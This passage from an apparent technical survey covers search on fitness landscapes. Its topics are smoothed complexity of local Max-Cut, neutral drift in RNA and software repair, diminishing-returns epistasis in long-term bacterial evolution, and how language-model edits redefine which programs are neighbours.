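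Smoothed analysis is a compromise between worst-case and average-case analysis. It adds a little random noise to the numbers that define a worst case and estimates how long the search then takes on average. Most of this work concerns Max-Cut, where the goal is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that the connections between the groups have the greatest total weight. The search moves one point at a time, and without noise it can take exponentially many steps. *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) proves that with noise, the search takes at most n^(√log n) steps for a network of n points, up to a constant factor in the exponent. This grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. For networks in which every pair of points is connected, *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut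 problems* (2018) gives an upper bound of about n^7.83.

Noise helps because a very long climb has to consist mostly of tiny gains, and random noise makes it very unlikely that every move in a long series has a gain that is positive but tiny. Chen and colleagues extended their result to every problem built from interactions between pairs of bits. The result doesn't cover NK landscapes with K = 2 in general, because a site's contribution there depends on three bits. Searches that make larger moves can also take very long climbs despite the noise. In *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*, Michel and Scott (2023) built a noisy network on which a search that may move up to three points at once can take about 2^(c√n) steps, for some constant c.

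Kaznatcheev suggests that very long climbs might explain why some populations never seem to stop adapting, which *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) calls open-ended evolution. One candidate is a laboratory population of *E. coli* that was still gaining fitness after 50,000 generations in a constant environment. But by one estimate, as few as 100 beneficial mutations spread through it in the first 20,000 generations. An ordinary smooth landscape easily allows a hundred steps, and Kaznatcheev concedes that the bacteria may instead have crossed a series of small valleys.

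Real populations would also have trouble following an exponentially long route. If ten million steps together double an organism's fitness, the average step raises it by less than one part in ten million. Selection can't act on an advantage much smaller than one divided by the population size (see the previous section), so it couldn't act on most of those steps in any population of fewer than ten million.

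The number of distinct values a score can take similarly limits the length of a climb in an artificial search, because each uphill step needs a higher score than the last. The landscape of Kaznatcheev and Volgering needs numbers that roughly double from one group to the next. If the score is instead the number of tests passed out of 500, no climb can have more than 500 improvements. This rules out an exponentially long climb, although finding the next improvement may still take a very long time.

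## Moving across flat regions

A score with few possible values, such as the number of tests passed, also produces many ties. A climber that accepts only improvements stops when no neighbour scores higher, but one that also accepts ties can drift through a neutral network, a connected set of candidates with equal scores. Each candidate along the way has different neighbours, some of which may score higher.

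Take strings of two DNA letters with these scores, and suppose that every other string scores 0.5:

| | Second letter A | Second letter G |
|---|---|---|
| First letter A | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| First letter G | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| First letter T | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The best string, GG, is two changes away from AA, and either change alone lowers the score. A strict climber therefore stays at AA. A climber that accepts ties can go from AA (1.0) to TA (1.0), then TG (1.1), then GG (1.3). This resembles the conversion bypass in protein GB1, except that the first step doesn't have to raise the score.

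Each string has six neighbours. A climber that tries them at random needs 18 evaluations on average to get from AA to TG, because at TA it is as likely to return to AA as to move on to TG. It needs another six to reach GG, for a total of 24. Random double changes would find GG in nine, so the detour is slower here. But if the two letters belong to a string of 100, and every change elsewhere is harmful, there are 300 single changes and 44,550 double ones. The detour then takes about 1,200 evaluations, while random double changes take about 44,550.

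Biological populations drift too. Nichol and colleagues report that a neutral mutation spreads through a population of N individuals with probability 1/N. A larger population produces proportionally more of these mutations, so neutral changes accumulate at about the same rate in populations of any size.

### The cost of a plateau

The five-bit gap from the previous section shows how a flat region compares with a slope and a valley. Suppose a string of 100 bits has five zeros left to correct. If each correction raises the score, a climber that flips one random bit at a time needs about 230 evaluations. If the score drops and recovers only when all five are correct, the (1+1) algorithm needs about 26 billion evaluations.

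If strings with one to five zeros all score the same and strings with more zeros score worse, a one-bit climber that accepts ties needs about 80 million evaluations. At 1,000 evaluations a second, that takes 22 hours, compared with ten months for the valley and a quarter of a second for the slope.

Crossing the plateau takes so long because 95% of its 79 million strings have exactly five zeros. From a string with two zeros, 98 of the 100 possible flips add a zero and two remove one, so the climber keeps drifting back to the outer edge.

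Drift is also slow along a narrow ridge, where it has no such bias. Suppose a ridge has 100 steps, and at each point one flip in 100 leads forwards. Reaching the end takes 10,000 evaluations if the score rises along the ridge, but 505,000 if the ridge is flat and one flip in 100 also leads backwards.

Over a long time, a one-bit climber that accepts ties visits every string on a plateau equally often. If it moves around the plateau quickly enough, the wait for an improvement is roughly one divided by the average share of neighbours that are better. In the five-zero example, only the 100 strings with a single zero have a better neighbour, and each has one among its 100 neighbours. The average share is 1 in 79 million, which gives a wait of about 79 million steps, close to the calculated value. If no string on the plateau has a better neighbour, accepting ties does not lead to an improvement.

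In 2000, Erik van Nimwegen and James Crutchfield called this kind of wait an entropy barrier. They calculated that populations cross such barriers orders of magnitude faster than they cross fitness valleys. They also found that the time to cross a valley depends much more on its width than on its depth.

### Adding ties to an NK landscape

Rounding can turn a rugged landscape into a flat one. Here are the scores of the three-site NK example from the section on measuring ruggedness, before and after rounding down to whole numbers:

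| | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Rounded down | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the original scores, a climber at 000 is stuck. After rounding, it can drift to 100 and 110 and then step up to 111, which takes about ten evaluations on average. But rounding also hides useful differences. With the original scores, a climber at 110 reaches 111 in three evaluations on average, because the other two neighbours of 110 are worse. With rounded scores, the climber may drift away first, which raises the average to 6.6.

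Theorists have added neutrality to the NK model in similar ways, for instance by allowing only a few distinct values in its tables. *From Royal Road To Epistatic Road For Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (Defoin Platel, Verel and colleagues, 2007) instead uses strings of varying length that contain blocks. A block is one letter repeated b times in a row. A string's score depends on which letters have a block somewhere in it, and the blocks interact like the sites of an NK landscape.

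Longer blocks produced more ties and fewer improvements. With eight letters and K = 4, the share of neighbours with equal scores rose from 86% at b = 2 to 99% at b = 4, while the share with higher scores fell from 7.0% to 0.6%. Steepest walks ended on plateaus more often and at lower scores. A genetic algorithm with 1,000 strings found the optimum easily when the blocks did not interact. It succeeded less often as interactions increased, and longer blocks made this decline worse. But a longer block also needs more correct letters before it adds to the score, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of ties from that of wider gaps.

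### Neutral networks in RNA

Much of the theory of neutral networks comes from RNA, a chain of the letters A, C, G and U that folds back on itself where letters pair up. A computer can predict the pattern of pairs, or shape, from the sequence. *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable* (Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert) uses an estimate that chains of L letters have about 1.76^L shapes. For 30 letters, that gives about 23 million shapes for 10^18 sequences, an average of roughly 50 billion sequences per shape.

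Sequences are unevenly distributed among the shapes. For chains of 30 letters using only G and C, Nichol and colleagues report that about 10% of the shapes account for more than 93% of the sequences. In *From Sequences to Shapes and Back*, Schuster, Fontana and colleagues found that sequences with the same shape are scattered randomly across the whole space and that extensive neutral networks run through it. Any sequence can reach every common shape by mutating a small fraction of its letters. A population can therefore drift a long way without losing its shape and encounter many other common shapes along the way. The finding doesn't extend to rare shapes, which are the majority.

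The sequences that fold into one shape can form several separate networks. Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011), in *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*, used a computer to fold all 16.8 million sequences of 12 letters. They found 57 shapes, whose sequences split into 645 separate networks, about 11 per shape.

The pairing rules explain much of this. G pairs with C or U, and A pairs with U. Single changes can turn a G–C pair into G–U and then A–U without breaking it, but they can't turn it into C–G without breaking it along the way. Each pair therefore divides the sequences into two groups that neutral steps can't connect, so a shape with three pairs can have eight separate networks for this reason alone.

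Distance travelled can also overstate how much a drifting population has explored. *Experimental exploration of a ribozyme neutral network* describes a variant of an RNA enzyme with 16 changes that kept 72% of the original activity. Almost all the changes were in one stem loop, which earlier experiments had shown could be removed without destroying the enzyme's function.

Drift may still help a population adapt later if the environment changes. *Genotype network intersections promote evolutionary innovation* reports simulations on the measured landscapes of two RNA enzymes. Up to 1,000 generations of neutral drift did not raise average fitness, but it let populations adapt faster once selection switched to the other enzyme's function.

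### When neutral networks open a route

A neutral network that borders many other shapes is less likely to be a peak. If each shape has a random fitness, a network that borders e other shapes is a peak with probability 1/(e + 1), as with single candidates on a random landscape. A single sequence of 30 letters has 90 neighbours, so it borders at most 90 other shapes, but a large network can border thousands. *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* shows that network sizes and the number of shapes each network borders are enough to predict the expected ruggedness.

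Greenbury and colleagues tested how often a route that never loses fitness connects two randomly chosen shapes in such landscapes. They gave the shapes random fitness values and defined a landscape's navigability as the share of pairs connected by such a route. Besides RNA, they studied grid models of protein folding and of tiles that assemble into larger complexes. They then randomly swapped the shapes among the sequences, so that each shape kept the same number of sequences but similar sequences no longer tended to share a shape.

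| Model | Sequences with zero fitness | Average share of neutral neighbours | Navigability | Navigability after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA, 12 letters | 85% | 47% | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Two assembling tiles | 54% | 49% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Protein folded into a 5 × 5 square | 82% | 29% | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| Protein folded into a 3 × 3 × 3 cube | 94% | 12% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Protein of 25 units, any fold allowed | 98% | 10% | 0.01 | Not tested |

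Redundancy alone is therefore not enough in most of these models. Similar sequences must also share shapes often enough to form connected networks. The tile model is an exception because it has only 14 shapes, and each sequence has more neighbours than that. Navigability also fell sharply when only some positions could change.

For longer chains, Greenbury and colleagues used shapes of natural RNA molecules. At 30 letters, every completed search that could use neutral steps found a route, compared with 52% of those that couldn't. The two kinds of search had different computing limits, and 6.5% of searches with neutral steps and 48% of those without reached their limit before finishing. If all the unfinished searches with neutral steps had failed and all those without had succeeded, the figures would be about 94% and 75%. At 40 letters, more than half of the searches with neutral steps were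 unfinished, so that comparison is much weaker.

A population may also fail to find a route that exists. In simulated populations with many competing mutants, about 30% of attempts reached their target along such a route with 20-letter sequences, and almost none did with 40-letter sequences. When fitness instead increased with similarity to the target shape, the populations reliably reached it. At least 99% of the completed searches then found a route even without neutral steps. A fitness slope towards the target can thus provide most of the access to it that neutral networks provide, and it also guides the search.

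Greenbury and colleagues caution that their models base fitness on shape alone. If a molecule also needs particular letters in its sequence to bind to something, its neutral networks will be smaller.

### Neutral edits in software

Many random edits to a program don't affect whether it passes its tests, which suggests that programs can have large neutral networks. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues copied, deleted or swapped random pieces of code in 22 programs, editing only code that the programs' tests run. On average, 36.8% of the edited programs still passed every test, and the share was at least 21% for every program.

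Weak tests explain only part of this. For four sorting programs whose tests cover every line and instruction, the average was still about 27%. Schulte and colleagues also inspected 35 neutral edits to one of these programs by hand, and all the edited versions still sorted correctly. Many differed only in the spacing of the output or in internal values that didn't affect the result.

They then made 250 neutral edits in a row to a small sorting program. The further the versions drifted, the larger the share of new edits that were neutral. In 1999, Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Martijn Huynen had predicted this effect for evolving populations, where versions with many neutral neighbours become more common because they leave more working offspring. Part of the increase came from useless extra code, but a smaller increase remained when the program was not allowed to grow. Edits to such versions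 are less likely to change what the program does, which is a drawback for a search.

Neutral edits can also fix bugs that the tests haven't exposed. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and made 5,000 neutral variants of each, without using the test that would reveal the bug. For eight of the programs, at least one variant passed that test.

Renzullo, Weimer and Forrest (2023), in *Evolving Software*, turned this into a method for finding repairs. They tried all 41,344 possible single edits to a small Unix program called units and found that 35.6% were neutral. They then combined neutral edits at random. Half of the programs with 190 such edits still passed the original tests, so each added edit had about a 0.4% chance of breaking the program.

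If one edit in several thousand fixes a bug, testing many neutral edits together raises the chance of including it. With n edits, the chance of a fix is proportional to n × 0.5^(n/190), where the second factor is the chance that the program still works. This product peaks at 190/ln 2, or about 274 edits, where it is about 100 times its value for a single edit. The measured peak was at 271 edits, where the fix rate was 2.2%, compared with 0.022% for single edits, a 99.5-fold increase.

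This method gains most of its speed by testing many edits at once, not by drifting to a place with better neighbours. The calculation also leaves out the work of finding the neutral edits, though a developer can reuse them for later bugs in the same program. Renzullo, Weimer and Forrest (2024), in *Combining Online Learning with Mutation-Based Stochastic Search to Repair Buggy Programs*, report that the method repaired more than twice as many bugs in a standard Java collection as either of two earlier evolutionary tools.

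The benefit of combining edits varies widely from bug to bug. For seven bugs in C programs, fixes were on average 42 times as frequent with the best number of edits as with one. For ten Java bugs, they were seven times as frequent on average, and for four of those, combining edits did not help.

Some fixes depend on neutral edits that work only in combination. *Neutrality and Epistasis in Program Space* (Renzullo, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) examined pairs of edits in several small programs. Combinations of neutral edits produced only 4.6% of all the repairs found but 62.5% of the distinct ones. A search that tried one edit at a time and demanded an immediate improvement would have missed the repairs that needed these combinations.

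## Why gains shrink as fitness rises

A search can also slow down while it is still finding improvements, because each one adds less than the last. Biologists call this slowdown declining adaptability. The longest record of it comes from twelve *E. coli* populations that Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept in the same glucose medium for more than 60,000 generations. Researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium every day, which allows about 6.6 generations of growth (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015, *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*). They also freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later compete a population against its own ancestor. Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, analysed six of the populations and found that nearly two-thirds of the fitness gained in 50,000 generations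 came in the first 5,000.

### Fewer improvements or smaller ones

A population may gain fitness more slowly because it has used up the available beneficial mutations, or because the same beneficial mutation raises fitness less in a fitter genotype. Biologists call the second cause diminishing-returns epistasis.

Both causes can produce the same average fitness curve. Suppose a genotype has ten possible improvements worth 0.1 each, and the population has a 1 in 1,000 chance of acquiring each remaining one in any generation. It gains an average of 0.001 per generation at first, and half as much once it has gained 0.5 and five improvements are left. Now suppose instead that ten improvements are always available, each with the same chance of being acquired, but their value falls steadily from 0.1 at the start to zero when the population has gained 1.0. The population again gains an average of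 0.001 per generation at first, and half as much once it has gained 0.5, because each improvement is then worth 0.05.

To separate the causes, researchers put one mutation into many strains of different fitness and compare each strain's fitness with and without it. If the population has merely used up its beneficial mutations, the added mutation should raise fitness by the same amount in every strain. If returns diminish, it should help less in fitter strains.

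### One mutation in many strains

In *Diminishing Returns Epistasis Among Beneficial Mutations Decelerates Adaptation* (2011), Chou, Chiu and colleagues took a bacterium that can live on methanol and replaced the pathway it uses to process formaldehyde with one from another species. This cut its growth rate to a third of normal. After 600 generations, eight populations of the engineered strain had gained 66.8% in fitness on average. The researchers sorted the mutations of one evolved strain into four units, three single mutations and one group of six, and built strains with all 16 combinations. Every unit raised fitness in every combination, but three of the four raised it less in fitter strains.

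Those three units reduced a shared burden. The engineered cells made too much of the foreign enzymes, which left many of the cells misshapen. Chou and colleagues modelled fitness as a benefit minus a burden, which in the ancestor were 1.141 and 0.141. In this model, a mutation that removes two-thirds of the burden adds 0.094 to the ancestor's fitness. If another mutation has already removed two-thirds, it adds only 0.031, because less of the burden is left to remove. The model predicted the fitness of the combinations with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.64 for a model in which each mutation always multiplies fitness by the same factor.

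Khan and colleagues (2011), in *Negative epistasis between beneficial mutations in an evolving bacterial population*, studied the first five mutations that spread through one of Lenski's populations. Four showed diminishing returns, but the fifth helped more in fitter strains. Sign epistasis was rare, unlike in the beta-lactamase gene described earlier. Chou and colleagues suggest that diminishing returns are typical of mutations in different genes, while mutations within one gene interact more irregularly. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) tested mutations in the same five genes or gene regions and found that their benefits depend on how common the mutant is, which complicates measuring such benefits.

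The yeast experiment in *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity* (2014) was much larger. Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues evolved 432 lines from a single clone for 250 generations and chose 64 of varying fitness as founders. They then started ten new populations from each founder and evolved them for another 500 generations. Populations from less fit founders gained more fitness. The founder's fitness explained 46% of the variation in gains, and its genotype explained only another 4%. Chance and measurement error accounted for the other half.

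Kryazhimskiy and colleagues sequenced 105 descendants of 13 founders and found about the same number of potentially functional mutations whatever the founder's fitness. If the fitter founders had simply used up more of the improvements, their descendants should have acquired fewer mutations. The researchers then disabled each of three genes in 18 strains. Each change helped less in fitter strains and made almost no difference in those about 8% fitter than the original clone.

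Harmful mutations can follow a similar rule. *Epistasis and evolution* (Johnson, Reddy and Desai, 2023) describes a 2019 experiment in which Johnson and colleagues put 91 mostly harmful insertions, pieces of DNA that disrupt a gene or its surroundings, into about 145 offspring of a cross between two yeast strains. On average, the insertions did more harm in fitter offspring, a pattern called increasing-costs epistasis. But individual insertions varied widely. Some had the same effect in all the offspring, while the effects of others depended on a single gene.

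A follow-up, *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations*, reports that the same insertions became more harmful on average over 10,000 generations of evolution in one environment. Fewer of the insertions followed this trend in another environment.

### How the supply of improvements changes

Mutations that have spread through a population may not be typical of those available to it. Couce, Limdi and colleagues therefore made more than 100,000 different insertion mutations in strains from Lenski's experiment and measured their effects on fitness (*Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, 2024). In one population, the share of insertions that were beneficial fell from 6.8% in the ancestor to 4.3% at generation 2,000 and 3.2% at generation 15,000. The harmful share stayed at about 20%.

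The beneficial insertions also mostly differed from stage to stage. Only 5.9% of those that helped the ancestor still helped at generation 2,000, while 77% had become neutral and 17% harmful. Couce and colleagues suggest that many of the early improvements disable the same cellular process, so the first one makes the others redundant. Other insertions became beneficial and partly replaced them. About 90% of the insertions that helped at generation 2,000 had been neutral or harmful in the ancestor.

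This turnover is consistent with the results of Khan and colleagues. The five mutations they studied had spread one after another in the same lineage, so selection had already favored mutations that work well together.

Lenski's populations show both causes of slowing, but smaller benefits appear to matter more. Johnson and colleagues report that Wünsche and co-workers used genetic markers to track beneficial mutations spreading through these populations. The mutations' average benefit fell sharply as fitness rose, which explained most of the decline in adaptability.

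### How well fitness predicts further gains

Current fitness predicts future gains well in some experiments and poorly in others. Persson, Stenberg and colleagues (2022) followed more than 18,000 yeast populations, each from a strain missing one gene, and found that starting fitness predicted almost all the differences in adaptation (*Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness*).

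*Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance* (2025) started from bacteria with different mutations in one ribosomal gene. Some of these mutants could not adapt further. Among the rest, those with less initial resistance gained more, but initial resistance explained only 25% of the variation in gains.

Lower fitness can also predict faster adaptation among close relatives but not between distant ones. Johnson and colleagues describe a study of four highly diverged *E. coli* strains in which less fit mutants of the same strain adapted faster, but less fit strains did not. Comparing scores is therefore a more reliable guide to how fast candidates will improve when they differ by only a few changes.

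Ardell, Martsul and colleagues (2024), in *Environment-independent distribution of mutational effects emerges from microscopic epistasis*, tested about 100 insertion mutations in 42 yeast strains and six environments. The mutations' effects declined with fitness at nearly the same rate in every environment, but the fitness at which most mutations switched between helping and harming differed.

A less fit lineage can overtake a fitter one. In *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived four clones from one of Lenski's frozen samples. The two whose descendants eventually took over were significantly less fit when sampled than the two whose lineages died out. A search that kept only its best current candidate would have discarded the eventual winners.

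### Three curves for the same slowdown

Whether fitness has a ceiling depends on how gains shrink as fitness rises. If x is the total gain so far and each improvement adds s(1 − x/C), the gain per improvement falls linearly from s to zero at x = C. When improvements arrive at a steady rate r, the total gain approaches this ceiling over time t as x = C(1 − e^(−rst/C)).

In a real population, small improvements also spread less often than large ones. Under the rule from the section on walk lengths, a mutant's chance of spreading is proportional to its advantage, so the rate of gain is proportional to (1 − x/C)². Fitness then follows a hyperbola, x = Ct/(t + h), where h is the time needed to get halfway to the ceiling. It approaches the ceiling much more slowly than the exponential curve does.

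If gains instead fall exponentially, the rate of gain is v·e^(−x/k), where v is the initial rate and k sets how fast it falls. Rearranging and integrating gives

x = k ln(1 + vt/k).

This curve has no ceiling. Once t is large, every doubling of time adds the same amount, about 0.69k.

Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski proposed a power law in 2013. It describes fitness relative to the ancestor, w, as

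w = (1 + bt)^a.

Wiser and colleagues' fit gave a = 0.095 and b = 0.00515. The rate of gain is then proportional to 1/w^9.5, so at w = 1.5 fitness rises only about one forty-eighth as fast as at the start. The fitted curve still has no ceiling, and each tenfold increase in time eventually multiplies fitness by about 1.24. They also derived a power law from a population model that combined diminishing returns with competition between beneficial mutations.

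Early data barely distinguish these curves. The table takes the fitted power law and adds a hyperbola and a logarithmic curve that match it at generations 2,000 and 10,000:

| Generation | Hyperbola | Logarithm | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 5,000 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 50,000 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.56 | 2.06 | 2.25 |

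During the first 10,000 generations, the hyperbola stays within about 0.03 of the power law, and the logarithm within 0.01. Good and Desai estimate the error in measuring one population's fitness at about 3%, so a researcher with only these early data could not tell whether fitness would stop rising at 1.56 or more than double.

Later data are evidence against the hyperbola. Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples of nine populations from generations 40,000 to 60,000. The hyperbola that best fitted the first 50,000 generations predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% over this interval, and the power law predicted 3.9%, but the populations gained 5.1%. The logarithmic curve in the table predicts 3.3%, much closer to the power law's prediction than to the hyperbola's. These results do not rule out a ceiling well above the fitness reached so far.

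By generation 40,000, the populations in Good and Desai's analysis had about 60 mutations each. Fewer than 30 of these were expected to be neutral, so most were probably beneficial. About half of all the mutations accumulated after generation 10,000, when fitness was already rising much more slowly.

Many models that fitted the fitness curve could not reproduce these counts. Good and Desai found that a two-stage model could. In this model, a burst of diminishing returns is followed by a long period in which the distribution of mutation effects stays the same.

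*Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (2026) reports a sharp change between generations 15,000 and 20,000 in how widely adaptive mutations are spread across the genome, which may be a genetic counterpart. The paper suggests that selection first improves some groups of traits while many others stall, then improves the groups in balance.

### Physiological limits

One explanation for diminishing returns is that some other part of the cell limits growth. Johnson and colleagues give a standard formula for a pathway with two enzymes in series. Output is proportional to 1/(1/E₁ + 1/E₂ + b), where E₁ and E₂ are the enzymes' activities and b represents other limits. With b = 0 and both activities at 1, the output is 0.50. Doubling E₁ three times raises it to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89, but it cannot exceed 1 while E₂ stays the same.

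*Epistasis: Just say no!* (2026) describes simulations of *E. coli* metabolism in which growth levelled off as mutations accumulated. This kind of limit on growth reproduced the pattern of shrinking gains.

But under the same formula, improving one step can make improving another more valuable. Doubling E₂ adds 0.17 at the start and 0.53 once E₁ has reached 4, because E₂ has become the bottleneck. A pathway limit therefore explains why repeated improvements to one step lose value. Explaining why improvements throughout the genome would all lose value requires a limit that they all share.

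Srivastava and colleagues use a definition in which mutations add up on a hidden trait and a curve converts that trait into fitness. A shared limit fits this definition. If the curve rises but flattens, every beneficial mutation still helps, but it adds less as fitness rises.

### Fisher's geometric model

In Fisher's model, described in the first section, fitness depends on an organism's distance from a single best combination of traits. Suppose there is one trait and fitness is minus the square of the distance. An organism starts 1 unit below the best value, and each mutation raises the trait by 0.3. The first three mutations increase fitness by 0.51, 0.33 and 0.15. The fourth overshoots the best value and lowers fitness by 0.03.

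With several traits, each mutation is an arrow in trait space. The combined effect of two mutations with arrows a and b differs from the sum of their separate effects by −2a·b, where a·b is positive when the arrows point in similar directions. Beneficial mutations tend to point towards the optimum, so two of them together usually raise fitness by less than the sum of their separate effects, and the shortfall is greater for larger mutations. Khan and colleagues found this pattern, with more negative epistasis when the expected combined benefit was larger.

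Schoustra, Hwang and colleagues (2016) derived predictions of this kind in *Diminishing-returns epistasis among random beneficial mutations in a multicellular fungus* and tested them with 108 strains of *Aspergillus nidulans*. They too found diminishing returns.

The yeast results fit Fisher's model less well. In that model, two founders can be equally far from the optimum but on different sides of it, so the same mutation would help one and harm the other. But Kryazhimskiy and colleagues found that the effect of disabling a gene depended almost entirely on the strain's fitness. They consider their results inconsistent with Fisher's model, except perhaps a version with a single trait. Chou and colleagues argue that diminishing returns don't require an intermediate optimum, since fitness in their model always rises as the cost falls.

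### Many interactions that average out

*Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* (Reddy and Desai, 2021) showed that a smooth decline in gains can arise without any shared limit. They argued that a fit genotype contains unusually many favourable interactions, so a random change has more to disrupt. Lyons and colleagues had recently proposed a similar argument.

Suppose a genotype's score is the sum of 100 interactions, each worth +1 or −1, and a mutation reverses the signs of ten chosen at random. If 60 are positive, the score is 20. A mutation then reverses six positive and four negative interactions on average, which lowers the score by 4. If 80 are positive, the score is 60 and the average loss is 12. The average effect is always −0.2 times the score. The share of mutations that raise the score falls from about 15% at a score of 20 to about 0.4% at a score of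 60.

The NK model has the same property, since a candidate's neighbours keep on average only a fixed fraction of its fitness advantage over the landscape's average. This explanation applies to harmful mutations as well as helpful ones, so it also accounts for why harmful mutations reduce fitness more as fitness rises.

Unlike a smooth physiological limit, the theory also predicts that a mutation with more interactions should have both a steeper decline and more scatter around it. Reddy and Desai checked this against the 2019 yeast data and found that the predicted relationship explained 42% of the differences in scatter among the 91 insertions, and 50% among the insertions that best met the theory's assumptions.

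It doesn't take very many interactions to produce a linear trend. Johnson and colleagues describe an experiment with 875 of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten yeast mutations, in which five to ten interactions were enough.

In one version of the theory, some genes have many more interactions than others. In the long run, fitness then grows with time t as t^(1/5), and the number of beneficial mutations grows as t^(2/5). From generation 10,000 to 50,000, the number of beneficial mutations would grow 1.9-fold, close to the doubling that Good and Desai report for all mutations. The match may be partly luck, because mutations spread one at a time in the theory, while many compete at once in Lenski's populations. If every gene has the same number of interactions, as in the usual NK model, fitness in the theory levels off sharply instead.

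### Regression to the mean

Part of the observed decline could be a statistical artefact. Researchers calculate a mutation's benefit by subtracting the fitness of the strain without it, so if they overestimate that strain's fitness, they also underestimate the benefit, which creates a false downward trend. As a control for such problems, Kryazhimskiy and colleagues also disabled *HO*, a gene whose loss should not affect fitness. A measurement artefact should have produced a decline for *HO* too, but they report one only for the other three genes.

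Choosing mutations to study because they are beneficial can also mislead. A mutation chosen this way is beneficial partly because it happens to suit that strain's other genes, so it will tend to do worse in any other strain, fitter or not. Couce and colleagues found that most insertions that were beneficial at generation 2,000 had no effect in the less fit ancestor, whereas diminishing returns alone would predict a larger benefit there. As a group, their effects in the ancestor were indistinguishable from those of a random sample of insertions, even after allowing for measurement noise.

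But this kind of regression works equally in both directions, so it can't explain why the share of beneficial insertions halved between the ancestor and generation 15,000. It also doesn't easily explain the yeast results, in which the benefit of disabling each gene fell steadily across strains with different mutations. In Reddy and Desai's theory, regression to the mean itself causes diminishing returns, because selection has picked a genotype with unusually favourable interactions and most further changes move it back towards the average.

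## How language-model edits change which programs are neighbours

A search stops improving when none of its moves leads to a better candidate, though better candidates may exist beyond the reach of those moves. The choice of moves matters especially when the candidates are programs, because a classical mutation operator may change one character at a time, while a language model can rewrite a whole function in one move.

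### One operator, one landscape

A mutation operator is a procedure that proposes a new candidate from an existing one. In Terry Jones's (1995) general model of fitness landscapes, each operator defines its own landscape. Changing the operator leaves the candidates and their scores the same, but it can change which candidates are neighbours and therefore which are local peaks.

Suppose a function should return the average of a list `xs` but ends with the line `return sum(xs) / 10`. It passes the tests that use lists of ten numbers and fails the others. If more tests use ten numbers than any other length, no one-character edit raises the score. The correct line, `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`, is seven one-character edits away, and every route to it passes through versions that crash or divide by the wrong number. The function is therefore a local peak under one-character edits, but not for a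 language model that can replace `10` with `len(xs)` in one edit.

Many searches use more than one operator. In *One Operator, One Landscape*, Jones gives each operator its own landscape, including crossover, which joins pieces of two parents. A search with two operators gets stuck only at a candidate that is a peak on both landscapes, so a second operator can remove peaks but can't add any. Jones's model also covers operators that take several candidates at once, as language-model searches often do when they put two or more parent programs in the prompt.

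### Neighbours as probabilities

A plain list of neighbours is too crude for a language model, which may propose one change half the time and another once in a million attempts. Jones's model attaches a probability to each move, as the rule of Nichol and colleagues in the first section does for genotypes. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the operator proposes program y when it starts from program x. The improvement probability of x is then

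p(x) = the sum of q(y | x) over all programs y that score higher than x.

If the proposals are independent and each has probability p of being an improvement, the search needs 1/p proposals on average to find one, and its chance of finding at least one in B proposals is 1 − (1 − p)^B.

A language model that picks its words at random gives almost every program at least a tiny probability, unless its settings cut off the rarest words. A search using such a model then has no exact local peaks below the global one, like the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. But a search with a limited budget is unlikely to find an improvement with a tiny probability, so we can call a program a practical peak if the search has less than, say, a 10% chance of improving it with the proposals it has left. The probability of improvement per proposal must then be below about 1 in 9,500 with 1,000 proposals left, or about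 1 in 950,000 with 100,000 left. The same program can therefore be a practical peak for a team with a small budget but not for one with a larger budget.

In a made-up example, a program of 1,000 characters could be improved in three ways, and the table compares how likely a random operator and a language model are to find them. The random operator replaces each character it changes with one of the 94 other printable characters, and the table assumes that it always changes the right number of characters. The probabilities for the language model are invented.

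| Improvement | Random replacement | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Change one digit of a constant | 1 in 94,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Change two characters that work only together | 1 in 4.4 billion | 1 in 200 |
| Switch to an unusual algorithm | Practically never | 1 in 1 million |

With 10,000 proposals, the random operator has a 10% chance of fixing the constant and almost no chance of making any other improvement. The language model makes the first two improvements within about 2,000 proposals on average. It then has less than a 1% chance of finding the unusual algorithm in the remaining 8,000, so the program has become a practical peak.

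With random edits, the wait for an improvement depends on how many characters have to change together, as with the gap of a Jump function. With a language model, it depends on how likely the model is to write the whole change, so a long but familiar change can be much easier to find than a short but odd one.

Changing the prompt can therefore help more than increasing the budget. Suppose asking for a new algorithm raises the third probability to 1 in 1,000. If the search uses that prompt for one proposal in ten, it finds the algorithm after about 10,000 proposals on average instead of a million, and the waits for the other two improvements grow by only 11%.

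### From random edits to language models

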